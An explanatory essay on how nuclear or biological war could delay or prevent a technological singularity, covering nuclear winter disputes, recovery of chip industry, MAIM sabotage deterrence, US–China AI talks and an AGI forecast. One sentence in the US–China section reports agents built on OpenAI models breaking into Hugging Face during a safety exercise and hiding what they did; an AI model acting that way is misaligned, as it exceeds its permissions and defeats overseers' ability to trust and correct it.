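The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The number peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s, according to *Extinction of the human species*. In January 2026, armed forces held 9,745 warheads for potential use and had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States together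 owned about 83 per cent of the usable warheads.

The long decline in warhead numbers may be ending. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that there are about 130 more usable warheads than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the overall total to start rising too, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while states deploy new ones faster. China has around 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country, but even if it had 1,000 by 2030, that would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile.

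New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Vinge asked in 2013 how mutually assured destruction would work with more than two sides, and nine states now have nuclear weapons.

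### From explosions to famine

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, follows the chain of events from a nuclear explosion to its effects on society. The committee reviewed existing research and did no modelling of its own. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit.

A nuclear explosion produces a flash of heat that can ignite material kilometres away, followed by a blast wave that wrecks buildings and starts more fires. With enough fuel and suitable weather, the fires may merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and sends a strong column of smoke upwards. Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima had firestorms in the Second World War. The Great Chicago Fire was instead a conflagration, a fire that spreads along a front, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which reproduces an early US government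 study.

The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight. This heats the soot and the air around it, making both rise further. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can remain for years. Less light then reaches the ground, so temperatures drop, rainfall decreases and crops fail. This global cooling is called nuclear winter.

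The best-known estimate of the resulting famine comes from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University. As Witze reported in *Nuclear war between two nations could spark global famine*, Xia and her colleagues considered six wars that would cool the planet by between 1 and 16 °C. They put the soot from each war into a climate model, used the results to simulate harvests of the main crops and fish catches, and calculated how much food each country would have if international trade stopped. Three of the six cases show the range. A kiloton (kt) is the explosive power of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kt.

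| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kt | 5 | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kt | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kt | 150 | 5.3 billion |

The last figure is the source of the 2022 headline *Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds*. Deaths from hunger would far outnumber deaths from the explosions, and most would occur in countries that took no part in the war. In the 1980s, SCOPE's *Food Availability After Nuclear War* had already concluded that lack of food might be the largest single cause of death.

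The US–Russia case is close to the upper end of what is possible. It involves more weapons than all nine nuclear states together had deployed in January 2026, and more than twice the 2,000 in the National Academies committee's largest scenario. The committee thought that a country at war would probably use about half its arsenal, whereas some earlier studies assumed it would use all of it.

The famine estimate also depends on what people do. If countries kept trading, grain could reach places where harvests failed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could get a balanced diet from foods suited to a darkened world, even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, and acknowledges that this depends on how much industry, energy supply and trade survive. But the war would also damage factories that make fertiliser and pesticides, so harvests could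 fall further than they would from the weather alone.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

Climate scientists mostly agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), they disagree about whether burning cities would put that much soot there. Two research teams simulated the same war between India and Pakistan with the same climate model and reached opposite conclusions. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the teams differ on where the soot comes from and what kind of fire to expect.

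One team, with members from Rutgers and other civilian institutions, started its climate simulation with 5 million tonnes of soot already at high altitude. The other team, at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, simulated every stage, from the fireball and the spreading fires to the global climate (Reisner et al., 2018, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*). In their scenario, each country used fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The simulated fires produced about 3 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million reached the stratosphere, too little for a nuclear winter.

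Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues objected that Reisner's team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, and had stopped the simulation too soon. They added that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in a rising plume, which would carry the smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and his colleagues reported further simulations with more fuel and said their winds were too weak to prevent a firestorm. They defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot that can rise high enough comes from the early stage of the fires. They conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research and that no firestorm had formed, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

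With far more fuel, Reisner's fires produced about 24 million tonnes of soot. About 1.5 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, which is still only about 6 per cent, so the share of the soot that rises matters at least as much as the amount of fuel. Condensation would increase that share, but neither side has settled the argument about this effect.

Even the amount of fuel is uncertain. The National Academies committee describes a standard way to calculate emissions, which multiplies four quantities:

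soot = burned area × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel burned.

An error in any of them changes the result in proportion. Some researchers estimate fuel from population, at about 11 tonnes per person. By that estimate, a district with 1,500 people per square kilometre has about 16 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to estimates for US cities, and a district with 20,000 has 220 kilograms. The same bomb could start a very different fire in a dense city centre than in a suburb.

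Concrete buildings can contain a lot of fuel. A survey of homes in Kanpur, India, found about 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor, regardless of the building's height. A ten-storey building would thus hold about 300 kilograms per square metre of ground it covers. It is unclear how much of this would burn at once, since concrete floors and walls may slow the fire and rubble may smother it.

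Small differences in how much soot rises can also grow later. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, simulated the climate after soot releases of 12 to 24 million tonnes. Doubling the release raised the peak amount in the upper layer, where soot lasts longest, from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes. Average cooling over years six to fifteen more than tripled, from 0.17 to 0.62 °C. With the smallest release, the world warmed slightly in the first summer. The study used a single model with a coarse representation of the stratosphere and started the soot at high altitude, so it cannot settle the dispute about fires.

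Another 2020 study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a detailed model of the smoke plumes with a global model and found that the climate effect would last about four years, not eight to fifteen. Recent wildfires are only a weak test of any of these models. According to Cheung and colleagues, the 2019 Australian fires put 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, of which only 2.5 per cent was black carbon. That amount of black carbon is about a tenth of even the Los Alamos figure.

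Ross notes that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories tend to expect severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. A laboratory that designs nuclear weapons has a reason to resist the idea that using them would be suicidal, and scientists who want to prevent a war have a reason to emphasise its dangers. Neither motive shows who is right about the smoke. The National Academies committee did not take a side. It judged that the most uncertain parts of the chain of events were the fires and their emissions, and the response of society. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

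Countries outside the war could keep their harvests if the Los Alamos team is right, though they would lose trading partners and much of their access to advanced chips. If Robock's side is right, even distant neutral countries might struggle to feed themselves, and fewer places could restart an industry.

### Engineered disease

A biological war could kill on a similar scale without damaging buildings. Earlier pandemics give some idea of how severe it could be. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people, less than 3 per cent of humanity, and the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population within a few years, but neither ended civilisation. An engineered disease might spread more easily or kill a larger share of those it infected, though no one has data on such an event.

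Estimates of the likelihood therefore rest on judgement. In *Forecasting Existential Risks*, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, about the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.8 per cent among superforecasters. For human extinction from the same cause, the medians were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at one in thirty. These figures all include accidents and terrorism as well as war.

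Disease would leave chip factories and power stations intact, but it would kill the people who know how to run them. If nine tenths of a factory's engineers died, the factory might be useless for years. A war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons would damage the facilities as well as kill their staff, and shortages of food and medical care after a nuclear attack would make any epidemic harder to stop.

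### Mass death, collapse and extinction

The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's population without causing a collapse, and a war could do the same to humanity. A war with fewer deaths could still cause a collapse if power, trade and government failed together and people could not restore them. The National Academies committee says that a breakdown in energy supply could disable water, food, health care and communications, and that hoarding or unrest could add to the damage. It adds that connections between countries can bring help as well as spread harm, so it is hard to predict where the damage would stop.

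Extinction is much harder to cause, because every surviving group must die out, including those on remote islands. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause it directly. Even if the famine estimate for the US–Russia war is right, roughly a billion people would survive, about as many as were alive in 1800.

Luisa Rodriguez examined harsher cases in *What Is the Likelihood That Civilizational Collapse Would Directly Lead to Human Extinction?* (2020). In the worst case, 99.99 per cent of people die, leaving around 800,000. She thought that even catastrophes this large were unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because the survivors could live on stored food while they learned to produce their own. But she did not try to estimate the chance that technology would stagnate permanently, so her conclusion gives little reason to expect that the survivors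 would eventually build new computers.

Rodriguez's survivors would also be scattered. A common rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long term. A population of 800,000 is far above both numbers, but an isolated group of thirty is below them. For humanity to dwindle gradually, as in Vinge's scenario, something would have to keep nearly all the groups small and isolated, or continue killing people after the war.

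Places far from the fighting have the best chance of avoiding this. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at which crops could feed New Zealand after a nuclear war. Its scenarios range from no nuclear winter to a severe one, and all of them assume that all trade has stopped, even with Australia. If such a country could feed itself, it might keep its schools, government and electricity, but it would have to manage without imported machinery, medicines or microchips.

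### Could survivors make computers again?

Ord gave several reasons to expect recovery. Isolated peoples have developed civilisation at least seven times. Survivors would have domesticated plants and animals, and reforging iron from old railings is easier than smelting it from ore. They would also find tools and books, and know that an advanced civilisation is possible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also considered recovery very likely, even if 99 per cent of people died. Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) treats collapse and permanent ruin as separate questions.

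The seven early civilisations are good evidence that people would farm and build cities again, but weaker evidence that they would industrialise again, because the Industrial Revolution began only once and then spread by imitation. In *Are We on the Road to Civilisation Collapse?* (2019), Luke Kemp, a researcher on societal collapse, compared civilisation to a badly made ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb. Few people today can grow their own food or make their own tools, so a modern society may have fewer basic skills to rely on after a collapse than an ancient one had.

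Books would preserve much of the theory behind computers, but not the practical skills of chip engineers. If nobody used these skills for fifty years, people would have to rediscover them. Small populations may lose simpler skills too. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmania's few thousand people lost several complex skills during some 10,000 years of isolation, because a small group has fewer experts for each generation to copy. Other researchers dispute his reading of the evidence.

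Vinge's software dumpster divers would have to work quickly, because hard disks and memory chips can lose their contents within decades. They would also need machines that could read the files they recovered. Old computers could run for a time on power from a dam or surviving solar panels, repaired with parts from broken machines. These computers could help people farm, design tools and copy technical manuals, but survivors could not make new chips by melting down old ones.

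Fuel is a more serious obstacle. Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Ord thought that abandoned mines and stockpiles would make the remaining coal easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century. MacAskill was less willing to rely on this, and argued for leaving coal in the ground partly so that survivors could use it. In *Out of the Ashes* (2015), the science writer Lewis Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. It might still be possible, since Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal and rivers can generate electricity, but charcoal and hydropower limit industry to places with enough forest or falling water.

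The size of the economy may matter even more for AI. Suppose 80 million people, 1 per cent of humanity, survive and rebuild a modern economy in which each can spend $100 a year on chips. Together they would spend $8 billion a year. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on its Arizona programme, so the survivors would need more than twenty years to pay for an equivalent, even if the chips cost nothing to make. A billion people spending the same amount each could pay for it in less than two years. The survivors would also have to recreate the suppliers of machines, chemicals and pure materials that the programme relies on.

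A small civilisation could start with simpler chips than today's. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, whereas a modern AI chip has tens of billions. Survivors might therefore build useful computers again long before they could train anything like today's AI. If records of good learning methods survived, they might need less computing power than we did, because they would not have to repeat the research. They might then have the software before they had the hardware to run it.

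### Delay or permanent failure

How long recovery takes depends mostly on whether industrial growth resumes. If war cuts world output to a twentieth of its present level and output then grows by 2 per cent a year, recovery takes about 150 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, closer to the pace before industrialisation, it takes about 3,000 years. During that time, another war or a natural disaster could undo the progress, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario.

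A simple model shows how repeated collapses affect the final outcome. While civilisation is working, let q be the yearly chance that it reaches a singularity, p the yearly chance that it collapses, and f the chance that a collapse is final. If these stay the same in every cycle, the chance that a singularity eventually happens is

q / (q + pf).

With invented values of 1 per cent for q and 0.5 per cent for p, the chance of eventual success is about two thirds if every collapse is final, and about 95 per cent if only one in ten is. In the second case, war would usually delay success for a long time rather than prevent it, though many civilisations might fall first. But the odds may get worse with each cycle if each civilisation uses up more of the accessible fuel and metal or leaves behind more dangerous weapons.

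A nuclear war would probably only delay a singularity if at least one large region could still feed its people and keep its electricity supply and engineering schools running. That region would have to replace far more factories and suppliers than after a conventional war. If no region stayed functional in this way, a singularity would have to wait for a recovery that might take centuries or more. The war would permanently prevent a singularity if it killed everyone, or if the survivors could never again support enough people, energy and specialised work to make advanced chips.

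Vinge proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which could survive a war here and preserve human knowledge. But a settlement would need the same things as a surviving region on Earth, and a few thousand colonists could hardly run a chip industry. A settlement could prevent extinction long before it could sustain the technology needed for a singularity.

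## Does competition over AI make such a war more likely?

In Vinge's scenarios, nuclear war comes after software has failed. Competition over AI could also cause a war if one country seemed about to build human-level AI and a rival attacked to stop it. The danger would then be greatest just before human-level AI arrived.

In an earlier example, a constant 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a civilisation-ending war left about a 90 per cent chance of getting through twenty years. If the risk rose to 2.5 per cent in the last five of those years, the chance would fall to about 82 per cent. Finding the software sooner would reduce the number of years at ordinary risk, but civilisation would still face the dangerous period because it comes whenever success looks near.

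### When a state might attack first

A preemptive attack responds to an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a decisive capability later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the attack was preventive. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

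With AI, the feared capability is a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026) define in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a state's ability to get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI could provide this, but a government might attack because it believed otherwise, even if it was wrong.

A preventive attack becomes tempting under five conditions:

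1. Leaders believe that the rival's lead will be decisive and that the rival will use it against them.
2. They think they must act soon, because they will be too weak to act later.
3. They can see how close the rival is.
4. They can hit targets whose loss would stop the rival or delay it for a long time.
5. They expect the cost of attacking, including retaliation, to be lower than the cost of waiting.

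A simple formula shows how these combine. Let p be the chance that the rival will gain decisive AI and use it to destroy the other state's independence, L the loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and C the expected cost of attacking. Attacking looks better than waiting if

s × p × L > C.

Suppose leaders put L at 100 and consider a nuclear war equally bad. If they think an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, s is 0.5 and C is 20. They would attack if they were 80 per cent sure of the threat, which makes the left side 40, but not if they were 30 per cent sure, which makes it 15. In practice s may be low, because an attack often only delays the threat. Iraq kept trying to develop a bomb in secret after the 1981 attack.

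### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the temptation to attack could become a form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to fear any rival that is close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled such an AI could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would put everyone in danger, so other states would have a reason to sabotage the project either way. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

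The threats escalate, starting with states spying on one another's AI projects. Hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that fails, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction. Under both, a state gives up a bid for dominance because its rivals can make it fail. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage before a project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore think MAIM can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Sabotage is also a much milder penalty than nuclear retaliation. A country can rebuild a data centre, so its rivals might have to attack repeatedly.

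Hendrycks and Khoja expect stability mainly because AI projects are easy to disrupt. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would slow it, so a state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. They hope these measures would prevent a reckless race for some years, until states could agree on something more dependable.

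### Red lines, hidden computers and escalation

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks a clear red line like the one in nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research fully autonomously. David Abecassis answers that such a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. They add that a vague red line can still work. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

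The comparison is weak because both sides would notice if a power grid failed, whereas research becomes automated gradually and inside companies. A foreign government would find it hard to measure the share of a company's research done by AI, let alone to know when it reached 100 per cent.

Rivals must also be able to find the computers they would sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says the whole approach assumes that states can detect a certain level of AI progress and prevent anything more dangerous by stopping it there. This is plausible if superintelligence requires one enormous training run, but much less plausible if the software is late because one insight is missing. A company that found the insight might be able to use its existing data centres, so satellites would have no new construction to photograph. It might also spread the work over many ordinary sites, and bombing those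 sites would not erase the idea. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest inspections and ways of verifying where chips are, but these would require cooperation between governments that fear one another. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept these measures.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AI projects would need enough security to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage them. If laboratories became very hard to hack or infiltrate, rival governments could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

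The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues doubt that sabotage would deter a determined state, because a sabotaged state loses only the project it would have lost by giving up, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would still push the state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if it carried on, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Those steps could easily mean war, since the earlier ones would have failed.

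Rehman's group also warns that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race itself. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even without a doctrine that calls for it. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, and a government that had attack plans and a public justification for them might attack sooner. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, unlike China or Russia, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet the United States was still at war with it in 2026.

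### Doubt, imitation and bargaining

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Burdette and Demelash from the policy institute RAND, examines which factors make preventive war more likely and applies them to AGI. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of views on how likely such a war is, and Hendrycks's at the high end. The newsletter Import AI summarises the RAND paper's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This puts government advisers in a difficult position, because explaining how powerful AI could become might itself raise the risk of war.

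Doubt could restrain leaders. According to Patell and Guest, a rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it are true, p is 12.5 per cent and the left side of the earlier formula is about 6, well below the cost of 20. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is still unclear, but might instead make the pressure to act especially strong.

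A state that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. The Soviet Union responded to the American atomic bomb by spying on the project and building its own bomb within four years. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former US security official Chris McGuire says China is now close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fully automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. That depends on the returns to software research, which nobody has measured well enough to tell.

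The leading state could also promise not to use its advantage to destroy others. Such a promise is hard to believe because the state would have to keep it even after its rivals could no longer punish a breach. Its leaders or their aims may also change. Private companies cannot give the assurance either, since foreign governments may regard them as part of the state. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo succeeded at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

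Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise would be enough to reassure a rival. Patell and Guest agree that this would be very hard if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. In less extreme cases, they argue, a promise only has to make attacking look worse to the rival than waiting, and it may only have to last until the rival catches up. For example, they suggest that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models follow. Some stronger measures would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use such an advantage to attack its rivals, though the most effective ones may depend on technology that does not exist yet.

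Other proposals would make an attack less useful. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. In the formula, resilience lowers s. The strategy conflicts with MAIM, which relies on projects remaining easy to sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using mathematical games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation between states.

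### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side having weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as submarines hidden at sea and mobile launchers on land. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that AI might find both by detecting faint patterns in data from many sensors. A state that could destroy all of its enemy's surviving weapons might no longer fear retaliation.

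An attacker would have to be almost perfect at destroying hidden warheads to eliminate them all. Suppose a country has 100, each on its own launcher, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying them all is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the same warheads were on only ten submarines, and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, but a new method of detection might find every submarine or none. The defender could respond with decoys, quieter submarines or more launchers.

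Fear of such a breakthrough could be dangerous long before the breakthrough happened. A government that expected its submarines to become visible in five years would have a reason to act before then. It might also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it was warned of an attack, so as not to lose them.

That would leave very little time for a decision, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. AI could give leaders more time to think by analysing warnings faster, but they might also trust a mistaken warning. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system trained for his job could not learn from real nuclear missile attacks between great powers, because there have been none.

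### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the same two measures. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

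In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were still setting up the channel. He added that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The channel could help prevent an accidental war. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If American agents shut down a Chinese hospital in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Both governments would need to make companies report serious incidents and agree on which ones to pass on. The explanation would also have to be believable, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an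 accident too.

Exchanging test methods might make progress more visible, although the plan does not require either side to reveal its results. Better information would reduce the risk of an attack based on a false alarm, but it could make an attack more likely if it showed that one side was about to pull far ahead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such commitments could make a hasty automated launch less likely, but neither government has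 explained how the other could check that it was keeping them.

The talks have done little to weaken the belief that the lead in AI will be decisive. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the limits work, China will find it harder to catch up, which could give it more reason to act early.

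They may also reduce the harm a blockade of Taiwan would do to China, because China already cannot buy the best chips and so would lose less if production stopped. China's foreign ministry warned of serious disruption to relations if the United States mishandled the question of Taiwan, in its account of the Shenzhen meeting summarised in RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin* (2026).

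## How likely are these outcomes?

Singularities and civilisation-ending wars have no known frequency, so all estimates of their likelihood depend on judgement. Some forecasters ask many people for their estimates and take the median. Others break the future into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine them. An early example of this second method, the 2009 web-based model *The Uncertain Future*, let users enter their own probabilities for progress in AI and for events that would interrupt it.

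### Ten steps to 0.4 per cent

In their 2023 essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. Under their very demanding definition, the AI must be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and companies must already be using it on a large scale. The $25 has to cover running the AI, a share of its training and a robot body where the job needs one. A superhuman AI that cost $1,000 an hour might bring about a singularity in Vinge's sense, but it wouldn't meet this definition.

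They listed ten things that must all go right, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots become widely available | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
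| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause or advise such a delay | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to 0.4 per cent.

The 60 per cent for algorithms reflects slow progress on tasks that looked easier than AGI. Companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars without replacing taxi drivers. Radiologists were in short supply seven years after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training them. Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, but after a decade they still couldn't get a simulated one to crawl. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was missing, but they still thought success more likely than not, because researchers had made major inventions in the previous decade and had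 twenty years left to make more.

The 40 per cent estimate concerns training time. People learn most skills by trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and complex jobs can take them decades to master. Faster chips would not help much if the AI had to wait for real-world results. An AI cook can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human cook can. An AI invented in the late 2030s that learned only as fast as people do would not finish its training by 2043. Developers would have to find a shortcut, such as realistic simulations or many copies that practise in parallel and share what they learn.

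For war, they started from other people's forecasts. Six superforecasters had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years at 14 per cent. At a constant yearly risk, that becomes 36 per cent over fifteen years. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 45 per cent chance of a war between great powers by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures of about 30 per cent for Taiwan and 10 per cent for a global war. They then raised their overall estimate to 40 per cent, because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely. If a severe war did break out, they thought there was a 75 per cent chance that it would push transformative AGI past 2042. The chance of avoiding such a delay is therefore

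1 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.70.

Most of this risk comes from a war over Taiwan, and only about 7 percentage points from nuclear war between great powers.

Removing war from the calculation would raise the final estimate only from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. The essay's argument rests mainly on the three steps for running costs, robots and production, which would keep the estimate down to 4.4 per cent even if both algorithmic steps and all five sources of delay had a 100 per cent chance of going well.

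### Objections to multiplying the steps

Multiplying probabilities in this way is correct only if the whole project fails whenever one step fails. Often, success in one part can make up for failure in another. Suppose a builder has five jobs to finish, each equally likely to run early or late by similar amounts. The chance that none runs late is 3 per cent, but the chance of finishing the whole project on time is 50 per cent, because early jobs make up for late ones. Similarly, in AI, a very efficient algorithm could make up for expensive chips, and clever control software for clumsy robots.

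The steps are also correlated. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver suggested that Donald Trump had about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to survive six stages with a 50 per cent chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent. Similarly, if researchers invented algorithms that could learn any job, those algorithms could help design cheaper chips and better robots.

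War, pandemics and depression may also overlap, since a war can cause a depression or spread disease. Forecasters who count the same disaster under two headings reduce the odds twice, but the effect here is fairly small. Multiplying the three terms gives a 60 per cent chance of avoiding delay. If every serious pandemic and depression happened only as part of a war, the chance would be 70 per cent and the final estimate just under 0.5 per cent.

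The most serious problem is that the list may leave out other paths to the same result. AI could automate AI research before it could do physical work, then help solve the remaining problems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this and thought it unlikely by 2043. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, and computers helped engineers design better computers, but neither led to a sudden explosion. They also thought research was limited by how much people were willing to spend on it, not by a shortage of clever people. This argument is weaker for AI that costs much less than a human researcher, and they accepted that such AI could speed up research enormously.

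"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" anticipates the objection that multiplying any ten probabilities gives a tiny number, and uses the Trump example itself. It says it allows for correlation between the steps by assuming, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. It also says that the steps don't depend on any particular kind of algorithm, and that its only narrow technical assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips.

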